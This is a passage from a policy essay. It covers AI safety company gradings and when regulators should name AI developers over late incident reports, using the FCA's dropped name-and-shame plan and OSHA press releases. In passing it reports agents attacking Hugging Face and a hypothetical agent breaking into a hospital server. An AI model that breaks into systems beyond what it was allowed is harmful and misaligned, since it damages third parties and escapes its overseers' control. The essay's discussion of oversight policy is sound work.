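| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The four companies that didn't answer have the four lowest scores. Perhaps careful companies are also more willing to answer questions, or perhaps the four got no credit for practices that outsiders couldn't see. Either way, disclosure raises a company's score, since one of the index's six categories is information sharing.

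Small differences in score can produce different headlines. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+. The press can also get the results wrong. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the scorecard has them the other way round.

The graders' views also matter, because the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify, because their customers add the safety controls. That is a reasonable objection to some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

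A good grade is also little help in predicting whether a company will break a rule. In an index released on July 7, the institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, with a C+. Nine days later, Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The graders had considered evidence only up to June 3, and they judged how OpenAI assessed risks without monitoring its systems.

### Whether the rankings have changed anything

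Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said that more than half of the companies now answer, after showing little or no interest at first. But he gave no example of a safety practice that a company had changed. Participation seems to have levelled off. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered for the December edition, compared with five of nine in July.

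Meta is the best candidate for a company that responded to its grades. It failed the first index in 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By July 2026 it had a D+ and had published a more detailed safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU legal deadlines approached, so the law is at least as good an explanation for Meta's changes as the grades are.

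But the graders also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. These companies have the four highest grades and knew the institute would grade them again, but competition evidently mattered more to them than a slightly better grade.

The institute gives each company specific advice, which makes possible a better test of the index's influence. For example, it recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI did this before any law required it, and companies that got different advice did not make similar changes, the index would deserve some of the credit.

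Criticism of a particular act has produced quicker results. Soon after the leak, Anthropic promised to revise its draft federal bill. According to Wiblin, its chief executive also conceded the company could have handled the matter better, but attributed the problem to communication. Even with the promised revision, the bill would not clearly let states halt a dangerous model.

The critics in this case knew what they wanted Anthropic to change, and Anthropic cares what they think. But xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Bad publicity may therefore have the least effect on the companies that most need to improve, so an authority would still need fines and court orders for them.

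### Naming companies before proof

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, normally names a regulated firm under investigation only in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 it proposed naming such firms whenever this was in the public interest, which would have led to more firms being named, according to Insurance Times (2025).

Naming a firm while it is still under investigation lets customers protect themselves, may encourage witnesses to come forward, and shows the public that the regulator is working. But some investigations end without a finding of wrongdoing, and by then the firm can have permanently lost customers.

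After strong opposition, the FCA tried to make the plan fairer. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said it would consider a firm's size and complexity and how an announcement might disrupt markets, and would ask for the firm's views, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee publishes FCA letter on proposed enforcement reforms and mortgage coercion* (2025). This didn't satisfy critics such as Lord Forsyth, who chaired a House of Lords committee that examined the plan. He called the consultation "an abject failure" and said the FCA had not made a strong case for such a fundamental change, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports.

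In March 2025 the FCA dropped the public interest test, citing a "lack of consensus". In June 2026 it also acknowledged that the proposals had surprised much of the industry, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA letter to Financial Services Regulation Committee on lessons learned* (2026).

This episode is weaker evidence than it looks, because the FCA never tried the new test, so nobody learned how many innocent firms it would have hurt or how many customers it would have protected. Many of the critics were also firms that the FCA might have named. But the episode does show that a regulator that can't explain what the public gains will struggle to defend naming firms before proving they broke the rules.

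The FCA kept some narrower proposals, which would suit AI quite well. Clifford Chance's *FCA drops name and shame proposals for regulated firms* (2025) lists two that had broad support:

- The FCA can confirm an investigation that the firm or another official body has already announced.
- It can warn the public about possibly unlawful activity by firms that operate outside its regulation.

An AI authority could similarly confirm an investigation into an incident that the victim had already made public, as California's attorney general did after the Hugging Face attack. It could also name a company that appeared to be training a frontier model without registering, since customers might otherwise assume it was complying. In all other cases, it could publish the issue under investigation without naming the company, as the FCA also decided to do.

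The small number of large AI developers is another reason to avoid naming a company before confirming a violation. Suppose an authority opens ten investigations among six large developers and confirms four violations. If it names the company each time it opens an investigation, most of the six will soon come under public suspicion, and readers will learn to ignore the notices. Readers would learn much more if the authority published only the four confirmed findings.

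Waiting for a finding works only if the finding comes soon. When the FCA (2025) wrote to Parliament about dropping the plan, it cited as progress five recent investigations that had closed with a public outcome in less than 16 months. An AI developer may release several new models in that time. Deciding whether a report was late should take only weeks, though, because the investigator mainly needs to compare two dates.

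### Candour, security and the choice of targets

The strongest reason not to publish names is that companies might stop reporting incidents. Suppose bad publicity costs a company $20 million in lost business and harder recruitment, outsiders discover one in ten hidden incidents, and a company caught hiding one is fined $1 million. If the authority names every company that reports an incident, an honest report costs $20 million. Hiding the incident costs an average of $2.1 million, because there is a 10% chance of losing $21 million, so a company that cared only about money would hide it.

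The authority should keep timely reports confidential and name only companies that report late or not at all. An honest report then brings no publicity from the authority, while hiding the incident still costs the company $2.1 million on average. The incident may still become public through the victim, who needs to know about it in any case.

A company that has already missed the deadline would still do better to stay silent and hope nobody finds out, because a late report would cost it $21 million. The authority can reduce this incentive by treating a company leniently if it comes forward before anyone else reports the incident.

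Publication can also help attackers. Hackers might look for a software flaw after reading that a company reported it late, and thieves might target a company named for protecting its model weights badly. The authority can leave out the technical details and withhold the name until the company has fixed the weakness. It should set a maximum delay, perhaps 90 days, and extend it only if a judge or another agency accepts the reason. Otherwise, a company could avoid publicity by never finishing the repair.

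Naming firms can also punish the most open ones, as OpenAI found after it searched its own logs. Keeping timely reports confidential helps, and so does publishing how thoroughly each company searched. If one company checked all of its agents' activity and found 80 losses of control, while another checked 1% and found two, the second company's true total could easily be higher.

Officials might also use publicity against companies they dislike. A fixed rule such as OSHA's cutoff makes this harder, but only if officials follow it. Before 2009, some OSHA regions issued almost no press releases while others publicised every penalty above a set amount. After OSHA set a common cutoff, regions still followed it loosely, partly because inspectors sometimes sent in information too late. To prevent selective publicity, a law could require the authority to publish every finding above a set level of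 seriousness within 30 days, and to give written reasons to an outside inspector whenever it did not.

The company should have a week or two to respond, and the authority should publish the response beside the finding. If a court later overturns the finding, the authority should announce this just as prominently. OSHA publicised the Gainesville penalties on the day it issued them, before the employer could appeal, so Johnson's results concern naming after an official finding, not after a final court judgment. Waiting for every appeal to finish would let a rich company postpone the publicity for years.

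### What current laws publish and keep secret

Under SB 53, most of what California receives stays confidential. The law exempts incident reports, and summaries of the risks of using models internally, from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The report can't include anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

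This protects candour, but it may give the public too little information. If the report counts ten incidents, readers can't tell whether ten companies had one each or one company had all ten. California could publish the number of companies involved and the number of late reports without naming anyone. It would need to be careful with details, because there are so few developers that a description of an unusual incident may identify the company.

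In practice, California names a company when the attorney general sues it. The complaint against OpenAI became public as soon as the state filed it, long before any judge could rule on it. This timing falls between naming a company when it is first accused and naming it after a finding, since the state has gathered evidence and has to defend it in court. But a violation that the attorney general settles quietly or decides not to pursue may never become public.

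The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list shows which models the stricter duties apply to, so a journalist who notices that a very large model is missing can ask why. It doesn't show whether the developers of the listed models have complied with the law. Separate confidentiality rules cover the documents the Commission collects.

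New York's new AI office will also publish yearly reports. These could show whether each registered company filed everything on time, which neither the EU's register nor California's summary does. The office should leave out the number of incidents per company, because publishing it would make companies that find more problems look worse.

### One late report under three rules

Suppose a developer's security team realises on March 1 that an agent has broken into a hospital's server. The law gives the company 72 hours to report this, until March 4, but the company decides to check the facts first. On March 10 an employee tells the authority, which contacts the company on March 12. The company files its report on March 14, ten days late. By April 15 an investigator has read the security team's messages and confirmed that the team knew about the break-in on March 1.

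| | Name at allegation | Name after a finding | Name only if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the public learns the name | March 10 | April 15 | Never, because the company has filed |
| The late company | Loses before it can explain | Loses once the facts are clear | Gains, because the delay costs it no publicity |
| A company accused by mistake | Loses | Avoids publicity | Avoids publicity |
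| Customers and investors | Learn early, but may act on a false claim | Learn five weeks later, with evidence | Learn nothing |
| Other developers | See that any accusation brings publicity, even a false one | See that late reporting brings publicity | See that they can wait until someone notices |

The hospital needs to know about the break-in at once so that it can secure its server and check patient records for damage. The authority should tell it as soon as the employee's tip seems credible, even if the developer's name stays confidential until April.

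Naming the company when the allegation was made would have given customers and investors accurate information five weeks earlier in this case. But if the employee had confused a harmless test on March 1 with a real break-in that the team discovered on March 12, the March 14 report would have been on time. By naming the company, the authority would then have damaged a business that had obeyed the law, and rivals might have taken its customers.

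Naming firms only for violations they fail to correct works for small mistakes, such as a missing contact address in a registration form. It works badly for incident reports, because a late report doesn't undo the harm the delay caused. If a company reports an intrusion at a hospital only when officials call, it has corrected the violation and would not be named, even though the hospital spent days unaware of the intruder.

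For late incident reports, the best general rule is to publish a company's name after the authority finds a violation, with leniency for companies that come forward on their own. If this developer had filed on March 9, before the employee contacted anyone, the authority could have kept its name confidential and published it if the company was late again within two years. Because the developer filed only after officials called, it should expect the authority to publish its name in April.
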